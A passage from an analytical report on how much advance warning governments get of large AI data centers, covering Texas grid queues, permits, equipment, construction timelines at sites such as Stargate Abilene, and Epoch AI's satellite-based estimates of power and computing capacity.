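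The utility AEP Texas reported 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030 in its own territory, nearly twice ERCOT's count of serious projects for the whole state. AEP warned that the timing would depend on available resources. Companies and grid operators evidently define a firm commitment differently, so observers have to check the definitions before comparing numbers.

Early applications cost very little. In June, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026), a company only had to fill in an information form to join the queue, and speculators did so hoping to profit from the boom. Serious developers also inflate the total. BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests* reports that companies apply at several sites and plan to go ahead with the best one. A developer that wants one 1 GW campus and applies in five places adds 5 GW to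 the queue. At a study fee of $100,000 per application, the five applications cost $500,000, which is small compared with the $32 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the Abilene site.

But an application without a finished study can still be for a real project. KERA News reports that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Houston Public Media that some projects had met every requirement and had still been waiting for years. A government that ignored the first two rows of the table would get few false alarms, but would learn of real projects only after the developer had signed agreements and construction of the connection could begin.

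### How long large consumers wait

ERCOT is replacing one-at-a-time project studies with batch studies. In the first, called Batch Zero, it sorts projects into three groups. "Base load" projects keep the capacity allocated in earlier studies. "Studied load" projects compete for the remaining capacity and may receive all, some or none of the amount requested. The rest must wait for a later batch.

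ERCOT's preliminary count in September was 362 projects in the batch, totaling 191.8 GW of requested power, and 373 outside it, totaling more than 300 GW, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). Some applicants were disputing the decisions, so the numbers may change. The screening removed more than half the requested power, but the remainder is still over six times what Epoch AI expects all AI data centers in the country to need by late 2027.

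Under the timetable ERCOT (2026) published in June, developers had to submit their studies by July 10, 2026. In spring 2027 they will learn how much power they can have, and by about June they must commit money and prove control of their land. The final transmission plan is due that fall, about 15 months after the study deadline, and the utilities will still have to build the upgrades in it. Because of the audit, ERCOT missed its August date for sorting the projects, but it still expected to finish the plan in fall 2027.

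Projects excluded from the first batch have to wait for the next, which ERCOT will open to applications in summer 2027. If that batch takes as long as the first, its transmission plan will appear in late 2028.

PJM, the grid operator for a large area that includes Northern Virginia, also wants to change its studies. In November, it proposed examining large consumers and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). In a case about the utility Dominion's transmission rates, Virginia's chief energy officer has asked for group studies of large loads, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*.

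These are all planned study times, so they aren't comparable with Berkeley Lab's median, which comes from completed projects. They also exclude the time needed to build lines and substations. A year or more of study helps an observer only if they have access to the applications, because most of that time passes before there is anything else to see.

### New rules on deposits and disclosure

A charge proposed in Texas could have made speculative applications for grid connections much more expensive. Senate Bill 6 already requires a study fee of at least $100,000, proof that the developer controls the land, and a financial commitment, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*. In March 2026 the state's Public Utility Commission proposed adding a non-refundable $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus, according to Mondaq's *Public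 Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*.

The commission dropped this fee from the final rule in September and gave developers more time to start using their connections, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. A project can now fall 24 months behind its energization schedule before the utility must tell ERCOT that the capacity is unused, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). An official might therefore see that a project in the queue is two years behind schedule and still not know whether the developer has given up.

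Senate Bill 6's disclosure rules may help more. A developer must tell the utility if it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. A draft from the Texas Legislature (2025) covered requests both inside and outside the state but did not require details of the other projects, and Butler Snow notes that developers may withhold or anonymize sensitive details. A utility can thus learn that a 1 GW application is one of several without learning where the others are. ERCOT can match applications within Texas if it recognizes that the same developer is behind them, but it may not be able to identify an alternative site in another state.

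For its audit, ERCOT planned to send about 130 questions to 461 data centers, including questions about ownership and on-site power. The list includes sites as small as 25 MW, a third of the usual threshold. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects that don't disclose their owners and finances could lose access to the grid. ERCOT plans to present the results in December 2026 but will keep individual answers confidential. The regulators have also recommended a law requiring data centers to register with the state (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*, 2026). If the legislature agrees, state officials would have a standing list of sites without needing a special audit.

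Federal rules are less settled. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees most of the country's regional grid operators, ordered them to defend or reform their treatment of large loads. National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* gives FERC's working definition of a large load as a new site of 50 MW or more on a high-voltage line. FERC's reasons for acting included speculative and duplicate requests, slow studies, and the risk that ordinary customers would pay for data centers' connections.

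The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. FERC has not yet ruled on them and may not accept them. In October it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power to large consumers that hadn't arranged matching generation, partly because the plan intruded on the states' authority, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). The federal reforms could reduce false alarms by making duplicates harder to submit. They could also reduce how much notice governments get of real projects, since faster studies mean shorter lead times.

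### Transformers, switchgear and turbines

Even with an approved grid connection, a data center can't draw power without transformers, which lower the voltage of the incoming electricity, and switchgear, the breakers and switches that direct it and cut it off after a fault. A site with its own gas plant usually needs turbines too. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that shortages of equipment and skilled labor threaten even projects backed by large technology companies. According to the same article, Goldman Sachs expects only 50–60% of announced data-center capacity to come online as planned.

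The wait for this equipment is one of the least certain parts of a site's schedule. As with chips, it depends on whether the buyer reserved a place in the manufacturer's order book. A developer that ordered transformers before choosing a site may have them when the utility is ready, while one that orders after signing its grid agreement starts at the back of the line. An industry average is therefore a poor predictor of the wait at any one site. For a whole power plant, Epoch AI's earlier estimate of two to three years at the largest scale is a rough guide, although smaller plants can take less time.

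Equipment orders are mostly private contracts. If a manufacturer publishes its total backlog, analysts can see that demand is high but not which data center will receive a particular turbine. Grid officials could find out more: Joshua Rhodes, a University of Texas researcher quoted by KERA News, said that ERCOT might judge whether a project is serious partly by whether the developer has ordered components. Land and a grid application are much weaker evidence of commitment and timing than an equipment order. Proof of an order would show that the developer had committed money, and the delivery date would help officials judge whether the planned opening was realistic.

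### On-site power plants

A developer that can't wait for the grid can build its own power plant. Abilene will run on gas turbines at first and add grid power as it grows, according to Epoch AI. Gas power is popular because it is relatively cheap and available around the clock, and because the plants are fairly quick to build.

Texas now encourages on-site generation. Under the Batch Zero rules, a developer can subtract on-site generation from the grid capacity its site needs, which makes a large connection easier to get. A developer can also connect before the utilities finish their upgrades if it lets ERCOT cut its power when local lines are overloaded. BIC Magazine's *NRG’s 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT’s batch zero process* reports that NRG, a power company, has proposed a 1.2 GW gas plant for a Texas data center, which it disclosed on an earnings call in August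 2026. ERCOT conditionally classified the project as a studied load, so a site with its own plant may still have to wait in the queue.

A developer can also connect to an existing power plant. In Texas, a rule from the Texas Secretary of State gives ERCOT 120 days to study such an arrangement and the Public Utility Commission another 60 to decide, about six months in total. In PJM's territory, FERC has required new kinds of transmission service for customers who are located beside power plants and agree to limit how much power they draw from the grid, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026).

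New plants that burn fuel usually need an air-quality permit. In the United States, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permitting requirements under the Clean Air Act. Epoch AI calculates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach this limit within hours, so data centers generally keep diesel for emergencies. Gas burns more cleanly, but a gas plant that powers a large site runs all year and can still exceed the limit.

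The air permit typically comes later than the grid application, once the developer has chosen a site and designed the plant. But the permit process is normally public, and the documents identify the location and the equipment, from which analysts can also estimate the site's size. If a developer seeks an air permit instead of a grid connection, officials who can read grid applications learn of the project later. Outside analysts lose no warning, because they never had access to those applications.

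The notice lost has two parts:

notice lost = months saved on the opening + months by which the first trace comes later

The hypothetical company from the first section opened its site after 24 months with a grid connection and after 18 months with a gas plant. Suppose that with either power source, it applies to the utility in month 1 and the first public permit appears in month 6.

| Invented case | Observer | First trace | Opening | Warning time |
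|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid only | Official with access to applications | Month 1 | Month 24 | 23 months |
| Grid only | Outside analyst | Month 6 | Month 24 | 18 months |
| Gas first, grid later | Official with access to applications | Month 1 | Month 18 | 17 months |
| Gas first, grid later | Outside analyst | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| Gas only | Either | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |

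If the company never applies for a grid connection, the official loses 11 months of warning, almost half the original total, and the outside analyst loses 6. If the company uses gas only until its grid connection is ready, as at Abilene, the official also loses only 6 months, because the company still applies early.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. A company that faces a longer wait for the grid, such as one that missed Batch Zero, could save much more than six months by building its own plant. Each month of delay in the air permit also shortens the warning time by a month, unless another trace appears first. Some developers may not wait for the permit. Epoch AI notes that xAI may have installed gas turbines before it had one. The turbines themselves could be the first evidence of the power supply at a site with no grid application or permit.

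## The ordinary course of data-center construction

A developer can order chips and apply for grid power without breaking ground. Construction is much harder to keep private, because the developer needs permission from local officials and then has to clear land that satellites can photograph.

### From land purchase to first operation

Estimates of how long a data center takes to build depend on the starting point. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) write in SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that more than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data center. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, the final testing before use. Sightline Climate (2026), an energy data company, gives 12 to 18 months for construction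 alone. These figures are compatible if developers spend a long time on land, permits and power before they build.

The table sets out the usual steps. The durations come mostly from single projects, so they are examples rather than averages.

| Step | How long it took | First public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Can be over four years before delivery | Deed, often in an unfamiliar company's name |
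| Zoning and tax agreements | Nine months from announcement to groundbreaking (CloudBurst, Texas) | Agendas of local meetings, tax agreements |
| Air and building permits | Five months planned, extended to eight (Project Jupiter, New Mexico) | Applications with the address and equipment |
| Clearing and foundations | Over five months (Ajman, United Arab Emirates) | Bare ground in satellite images |
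| Steel and roof | Roof on about 8 months after clearing at Abilene, over 12 at Ajman | Satellite images |
| Fit-out | Five months by Epoch AI's rule, eight for one Abilene building | Chillers, generators, substation |
| First operation | | Company statements, heat from cooling units |
| Further buildings | Two to five months apart (Abilene) | The same traces again |

The steps can overlap or change order. CloudBurst broke ground in November 2025, five months before the county approved the project, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

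The early documents can be public but hard to connect to an AI developer. Oracle will equip Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico, for OpenAI, but Acoma, LLC applied for its air permits. Its gas pipeline contract is in the name of Green Chile Ventures, which Knuhtsen and colleagues think is probably an Oracle subsidiary. For other projects, the company's name is public. GlobeSt reports that the planning commission in Wilmington, Ohio, postponed a decision on an Amazon Web Services data center because of "unanswered questions".

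Free satellite images can show land clearing within days of its start if there are no clouds. But cleared land looks much the same whether the owner is building a data center or a warehouse. At Ajman, the Federation of American Scientists found two fenced construction yards in an image from May 2024, more than five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. The Federation was looking back, however, and already knew that a data center stood there. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts tell data centers from warehouses and factories by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. Much of this equipment is installed late, so analysts using satellite images alone may identify a data center only a few months before it opens. Those who match the cleared land to a permit can have more than a year's warning.

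### Epoch AI's measurements

The range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW comes from a study by Epoch AI (2025), *Build times for gigawatt-scale data centers can be 2 years or less*. The study covers large American campuses that belong to or serve companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and Epoch AI dates three milestones for each:

- Construction starts when land clearing or building work becomes visible, which Epoch AI checks against satellite images or local permits.
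- First operation is the earliest sign that the site is drawing power for its computers. Epoch AI infers it from official documents or from images of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment.
- The 1 GW mark is the earliest date on which the whole campus has at least 1 GW of facility power, even if more buildings are still to come.

The study counts from when the ground is cleared, so it leaves out the time developers spend on land, zoning and permits. Its range therefore understates the full lead time and measures warning time only for someone who recognises a site at clearing. The dates are also approximate because permits and sharp images arrive at irregular intervals. A campus may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time an update shows that it has passed 1 GW. Companies add to the uncertainty by using "operational" both for a building that has power and for one with working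 computers.

The sample favours projects that succeed, because Epoch AI's database includes a planned site only if construction has begun and Epoch AI thinks the site has a significant chance of being finished. A government can therefore use the study to estimate how long a serious project takes after site clearing, but not how many announced projects will reach that stage.

When Epoch AI has no better evidence of first operation, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time for fit-out. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI postpones the date until the equipment appears. By this rule, an observer who sees a newly finished roof has about five months before the building starts running. If the latest clear image is several weeks old, the observer has that much less time.

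The 150-day rule is an assumption about typical buildings, so opening dates that Epoch AI derived from it cannot be used to test the rule. A fairer test is a building in Abilene for which the owner later released information.

### Stargate Abilene, building by building

Stargate is a $500 billion data-center program of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Its first campus, in Abilene, has eight buildings with 103 MW of IT power each. The dates and capacities below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The last column shows how long the campus would need to repeat Grok 4's training run if it did nothing else, based on the round figures from the first section.

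| Estimated date | Buildings running | Months since clearing began | IT power | H100e | Days to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 16 | 103 MW | 127,000 | 152 |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 19 | 206 MW | 255,000 | 76 |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 24 | 412 MW | 509,000 | 38 |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 27 | 618 MW | 764,000 | 25 |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 29 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 19 |

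Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings at the end of May 2024. By late June 2025 Building 1 had its chillers, and Oracle had begun delivering racks of Nvidia chips. Three months later the building was running. It alone had more computing power than the chips that trained Grok 4, and it could have completed a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month.

Epoch AI estimates facility power at 147 MW per building, so six buildings have 882 MW and the campus passed 1 GW only with the seventh, 29 months after clearing began and 13 months after Building 1 opened. A government that used the 1 GW mark as its deadline would have given OpenAI more than a year to train a model as large as Grok 4 there. Whether OpenAI did so isn't public.

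Other Stargate campuses will have even longer gaps between the first building and the last. In Shackelford County, Texas, construction began in the third quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The developer, Vantage, planned to hand over the first building in late 2026, but Epoch AI doesn't expect the whole campus to be finished until the end of 2028. In Milam County, also in Texas, the first building is due in October 2026, according to regulatory filings, and Epoch AI again expects the campus to be finished at the end of 2028.

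The dates are uncertain even at Abilene, one of the best-documented sites in the world. Only the September 2026 date comes from a clear statement by one of the companies. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips were ready to use. At Shackelford, delivery means handing the tenant an empty building, before the racks go in. The date for Building 2 is the completion date in a filing with a Texas regulator, and later images are consistent with it.

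Building 4 is the fairer test of the 150-day rule. Its roof was complete by September 26, 2025, so under the rule it should have opened by February 23, 2026. In mid-January the building still lacked about a fifth of its chillers, but by March 24 it looked finished, so Epoch AI's April report counted four buildings as running. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which is the capacity of two buildings. Epoch AI moved the opening date for Buildings 3 and 4 to May 23, about eight months after Building 4's roof was complete. For several weeks, Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power at Abilene had been twice the correct figure.

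The November date is even less well supported. Epoch AI judged that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had in September 2025, and that Building 3 had needed seven more months from then. But by Epoch AI's revised date, Building 3 needed eight, and the same reasoning would put the last two buildings in mid-November.

A building that looks finished may not have power. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a building at a site in Vineland with cooling units installed across the roof. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction sites, needed a drone with a thermal camera to find that the units were all cold, which meant no computers were running underneath.

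The user of a site can also change during construction. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but then decided to put the additional capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has since taken over an adjacent 900 MW site with the same builder. An observer who had counted the expansion as OpenAI's would have named the wrong user, though the capacity estimate would have been about right.

### How often schedules slip

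The most widely quoted figure on delays comes from Sightline Climate, which estimated in March 2026 that 30–50% of the world's data-center capacity due that year would probably not open by the end of the year. It was tracking 777 sites of more than 50 MW. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 GW, were due in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had made no visible progress since being announced.

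The estimate changed as other outlets repeated it. Sightline Climate's own statement covers global capacity and includes no figure for cancellations, but Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, applied the estimate to the United States and to projects "delayed or canceled". Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) keeps the global scope and adds that most of the 5 GW under construction is in the United States. In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, attributed the estimate to a firm called Currence, with the same figures of 777 sites and 5 GW under construction. This isn't independent confirmation, because a new count after several more months of building would be very unlikely to produce identical numbers.

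Sightline Climate's figures are also hard to reconcile. If construction takes at least 12 months, none of the 11 GW that had not started by March could open by December, and more than two-thirds of the total would be late. Sightline Climate estimates that only 30–50% will be late, so it must expect some developers to build much faster than usual or think that some sites are further along than they appear. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports Sightline Climate's view that the unstarted capacity could open on time only with "dramatic acceleration".

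Sightline Climate found that 26% of the data-center capacity due in 2025 was late and that developers had moved the opening dates of another 10%. Semafor reports the same percentages as shares of 110 projects rather than of capacity. On this evidence, roughly a third of projects miss their original dates.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think Sightline Climate's estimate for 2026 is badly wrong because it tracks mainly large public announcements, many of them by inexperienced developers with no financing or equipment. They say that two of the largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction at their own sites. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the capacity that such companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 by only about 1%, and its forecast for rented data centers by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts and has an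 interest in disparaging free ones, and a forecast that hardly changes isn't necessarily right. But its examples are persuasive. A developer called Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work. CloudBurst plans 1.2 GW, only 50 MW of it in 2026, yet some public estimates count the full 1.2 GW as due that year.

Databases differ on how much capacity companies have already built. Axios, citing Sightline Climate's global data, reports nearly 6 GW of new capacity in 2025. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) gives about 11 GW for the United States alone. Because these totals differ so much, analysts cannot apply a percentage from one database to another's list of sites.

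Developers are building faster once they start, but most of the announced projects have not started on time. Among 138 American projects due in 2025, SynMax found that the median time from the first structure to opening was five months shorter than in its older data. Nearly 600 projects, totaling more than 30 GW, had once claimed a 2026 opening date. By April, SynMax considered only about 200 of them, totaling 10 GW, likely to open in 2026.

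Projects under construction also fall behind schedule. SynMax judged about 40% of American sites due in 2026 to be at risk of opening more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026), which describes data first reported by the *Financial Times*. One was Shackelford, where six plots had been cleared but only one showed signs of building. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. OpenAI and Oracle replied that the work was on schedule. Part of the dispute may be over how much was due in 2026. Tom's Hardware gives late 2026 as the delivery date for the whole 1.4 GW project, while in Epoch AI's account Vantage had promised only the first building by then, and an image from mid-April showed workers putting on its roof.

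Companies' first schedules are often too optimistic. In October 2024 Khazna said its Ajman site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025 it had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. That month it also announced that the steel structures were complete, although an image taken eighteen days earlier showed unfinished foundations. DataOne, a builder in New Jersey, promised the cloud company Nebius its first 50 MW in four months. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the shell went up very quickly, but late equipment and slow installation stretched the job to 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry.

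The longest delay that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe is at Project Jupiter. In June 2026 Oracle expected to hand over the campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029, because New Mexico refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land and federal regulators then opened a full review of the route. Epoch AI had seen foundation work at the site in February. Foundation work is good evidence that a developer is serious, but it does not show that the site will have power when the building is ready.

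### What delays do to a warning system

If a site is delayed after an observer has recognised it, the warning time grows by the length of the delay. For example, a site identified 16 months before its planned opening that opens six months late gives 22 months of warning. A government that needs 12 months to carry out a measure would then have 10 months of usable notice instead of 4. But officials can't count on the extra six months beforehand, because the site may open on schedule.

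Delays and cancellations also cause false alarms. On SynMax's figures, an official who prepared for every project announced for 2026 would have prepared for about three openings for each one likely to happen that year. Some of the others will open later, but the official would still have used staff time and political capital on them too early. Waiting for stronger evidence reduces this waste but leaves less time to prepare.

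| Evidence the official waits for | Time left until the building opens | Why the alarm could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Varies widely | No land, financing or equipment |
| Land clearing | 16 months (Abilene, Building 1) | The developer may pause, or power may not arrive |
| Finished roof | 5 months by Epoch AI's rule, up to 8 at Abilene | Cooling or power equipment may be late |
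| Chillers in place | 3 to 4 months (Abilene, Buildings 1 and 3) | The building may have no power or chips |

Land clearing is the last of these signs that leaves any usable notice for the 12-month measure. Waiting for it filters out most speculative projects but not all false alarms. For example, Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025. Such a delay also gives no extra notice of a training run that needs only the first phase.

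## Estimating a site's size and opening date from public traces

An observer can use cleared land and new chillers as evidence only after finding the site and estimating how much computing power it will have. Epoch AI tries to do both for the world's largest AI data centers. It publishes its method and estimates, and has published forecasts since November 2025, which can now be compared with a year of outcomes.

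### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually learns of data centers from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and then looks for them in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts scanned images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts can also find one site while searching for another. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

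Public records can help locate a data center when the company won't give its address. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a large AI data center near Atlanta and confirmed that it was in Fayetteville, but wouldn't say where. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) describes how the newspaper used an open-records request to narrow the location to the only suitable site with a permit. The data center had opened the month before, so this gave no advance notice. But land clearing had started about two and a half years before the opening, in April 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

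In its imagery guide, the Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images are a good way to find unknown data centers. The buildings may look too ordinary to recognise without a tip, and automated searches are still mostly hypothetical. An analyst could easily miss a site that nobody had announced, reported on or filed a permit for under a recognisable name.

### What the images show

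Once analysts have a location, they look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Cooling units are rectangular blocks with fans on top, and they sit on the roof or around the building. Generators are plain boxes in a row along a wall. According to the Federation of American Scientists, generators can be distinguished from cooling units by their lack of fans, and a huge building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

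Any of these features may be hidden. Substations in China are often inside rectangular buildings, and those in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also be indoors. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, even though each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI therefore can't estimate their size from cooling equipment. This affects the campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which is one of the two largest AI data centers in the world. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

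Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres, enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Analysts need a resolution of about 30 centimetres to count the fans on a chiller. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. A government could afford one every week. Outside researchers buy far fewer, and Epoch AI has only three for the whole Fayetteville campus.

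Analysts can also use images to correct the dates that companies and the press give. DataCenterNews US's *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024 and the opening of those buildings to June 2025, 16 months later. The DataCenterNews US article also describes the campus as "fully operational" in October 2025, when only seven of about 30 planned buildings were running, according to Epoch AI.

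It is harder to see whether a finished building is running. At Abilene, analysts compared neat rows of parked cars outside one building with construction trucks outside the next. Heat is better evidence. In August 2026 a company flew an infrared drone over part of Prometheus, where Meta has put computers in large tents. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* reports that the roof vents of four of six tents were bright, and that the gas plant beside them was running at about 69% of capacity. Four-sixths is 67%, so the two observations agreed. The Federation of American Scientists thinks a thermal satellite launched in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, could show such differences.

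### What permits add

Applications for air-quality permits give the number of diesel backup generators at a data center and the capacity of each. Builders often size the generators to carry the whole site, so their total capacity gives a first estimate of its peak power. Epoch AI cautions that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. An application may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

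Permits are most useful early on, because builders install cooling units too late for analysts to count them a year or two before a site opens. When Epoch AI forecast the next 14 buildings at New Carlisle, it took the figure for their power from an air permit filed in May 2026 and assumed that Amazon would install its next generation of chips. To estimate the opening date, it noted how far the foundations had progressed in May and added the 22 months that the earlier buildings had needed from the same stage, which gave March 2028.

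That is almost two years' notice of about 900 MW of additional IT power. However, the date is uncertain, because the same record describes the land as bare, with no visible foundations, in an image from June 3, 2026. If that observation is right, the 22 months should start later.

### From cooling units to computing power

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment limits how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI compared the specifications of several hundred cooling products and found that capacity depends closely on visible features such as the number and diameter of the fans. Its estimates then follow four formulas:

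IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The cooling overhead accounts for the additional heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. The server and IT overheads account for the ordinary processors, memory and networking around each AI chip. Together, these two overheads usually multiply the chip's own power by about 1.74.

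One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every three gallons a minute removes 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit figure equals 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

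A building's cooling capacity should lie between its IT power and its facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the IT power here would be between 175 and 210 MW. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives only 79 MW for each building, less than half of what an analyst would have estimated from the image alone. Either much of the cooling capacity is spare, or Epoch AI trusts other evidence more.

To get from 79 MW to computing power, an analyst has to know or guess the type of chip. Another site shows what Google's TPU v7 needs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* credits Lake Mariner, which Anthropic uses, with 125,600 of these chips, 210 MW of IT power and 293,000 H100e. That is 1.67 kilowatts per chip, including the overheads, and 2.33 H100e per chip. For an Omaha building full of the same chips,

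number of chips = 79 MW ÷ 1.67 kW ≈ 47,000

computing power = 47,000 × 2.33 ≈ 110,000 H100e

This almost exactly matches the 111,000 H100e that Epoch AI adds for the third Omaha building, which it thinks opened around the end of June 2026.

The first Omaha building has the same IT power but only 40,000 H100e, because it opened in 2024 with older chips. Epoch AI expects the fifth to have about 400,000 in July 2028. Analysts can therefore learn little about computing power from power estimates unless they also know the generation of chips. Companies seldom disclose this, so Epoch AI usually infers it from the chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

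In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the five Omaha buildings to be complete in July 2027 with 320,000 H100e. By September, it expected completion a year later with 904,000 H100e. The delay probably raised the estimate, since a building that opens later gets newer chips.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI could compare its cooling estimate with the true capacity in two cases, including the Omaha towers, and both estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other reference, such as a known number of chips, its estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of the reference value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit these reference data, so the comparison isn't an independent test. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it.

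Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 MW. For sites that have held the record for computing power, the 80% margins are a factor of 1.3 for computing power and three months either way for opening dates. For other sites, which Epoch AI has studied less, they are a factor of 1.5 and six months.

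Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling units turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

Several imperfect estimates together are more useful than one. For each Abilene building, six estimates of facility power ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists estimated capacity from a substation by comparing it with one that the local utility had labelled as 150 MW. The two looked about the same size, and the utility had also planned the newer one for 150 MW. Estimates from the site's cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. That range included the published figure of 300 MW but was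 too wide to be a good guide without it.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because analysts could hardly extract the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation replied that images are good for checking construction and for broad estimates of capacity. Evidence since then supports the Federation on power consumption, but Heim and Pilz still have a strong case on chips, because analysts estimate them from a company's purchases and almost never from the images.

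### What the database leaves out

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's operating AI computing power in November 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales. A year earlier, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the total.

Much of the capacity missing from Epoch AI's database is left out by the inclusion criteria, not hidden. The database mostly excludes data centers that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives the usual threshold for inclusion as about 100 MW of IT power when the site is complete. The threshold is lower outside the United States. Smaller sites are also harder to find, and together they could provide a great deal of computing power. These gaps matter little to a government worried about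 one record-breaking campus, since Epoch AI searches for the largest sites first, but the database would give poor warning of many small sites working together.

Most of Epoch AI's forecasts reach no more than two to three years ahead. Even a perfect estimate of a building's size and opening date may not show who will use it, because contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret.

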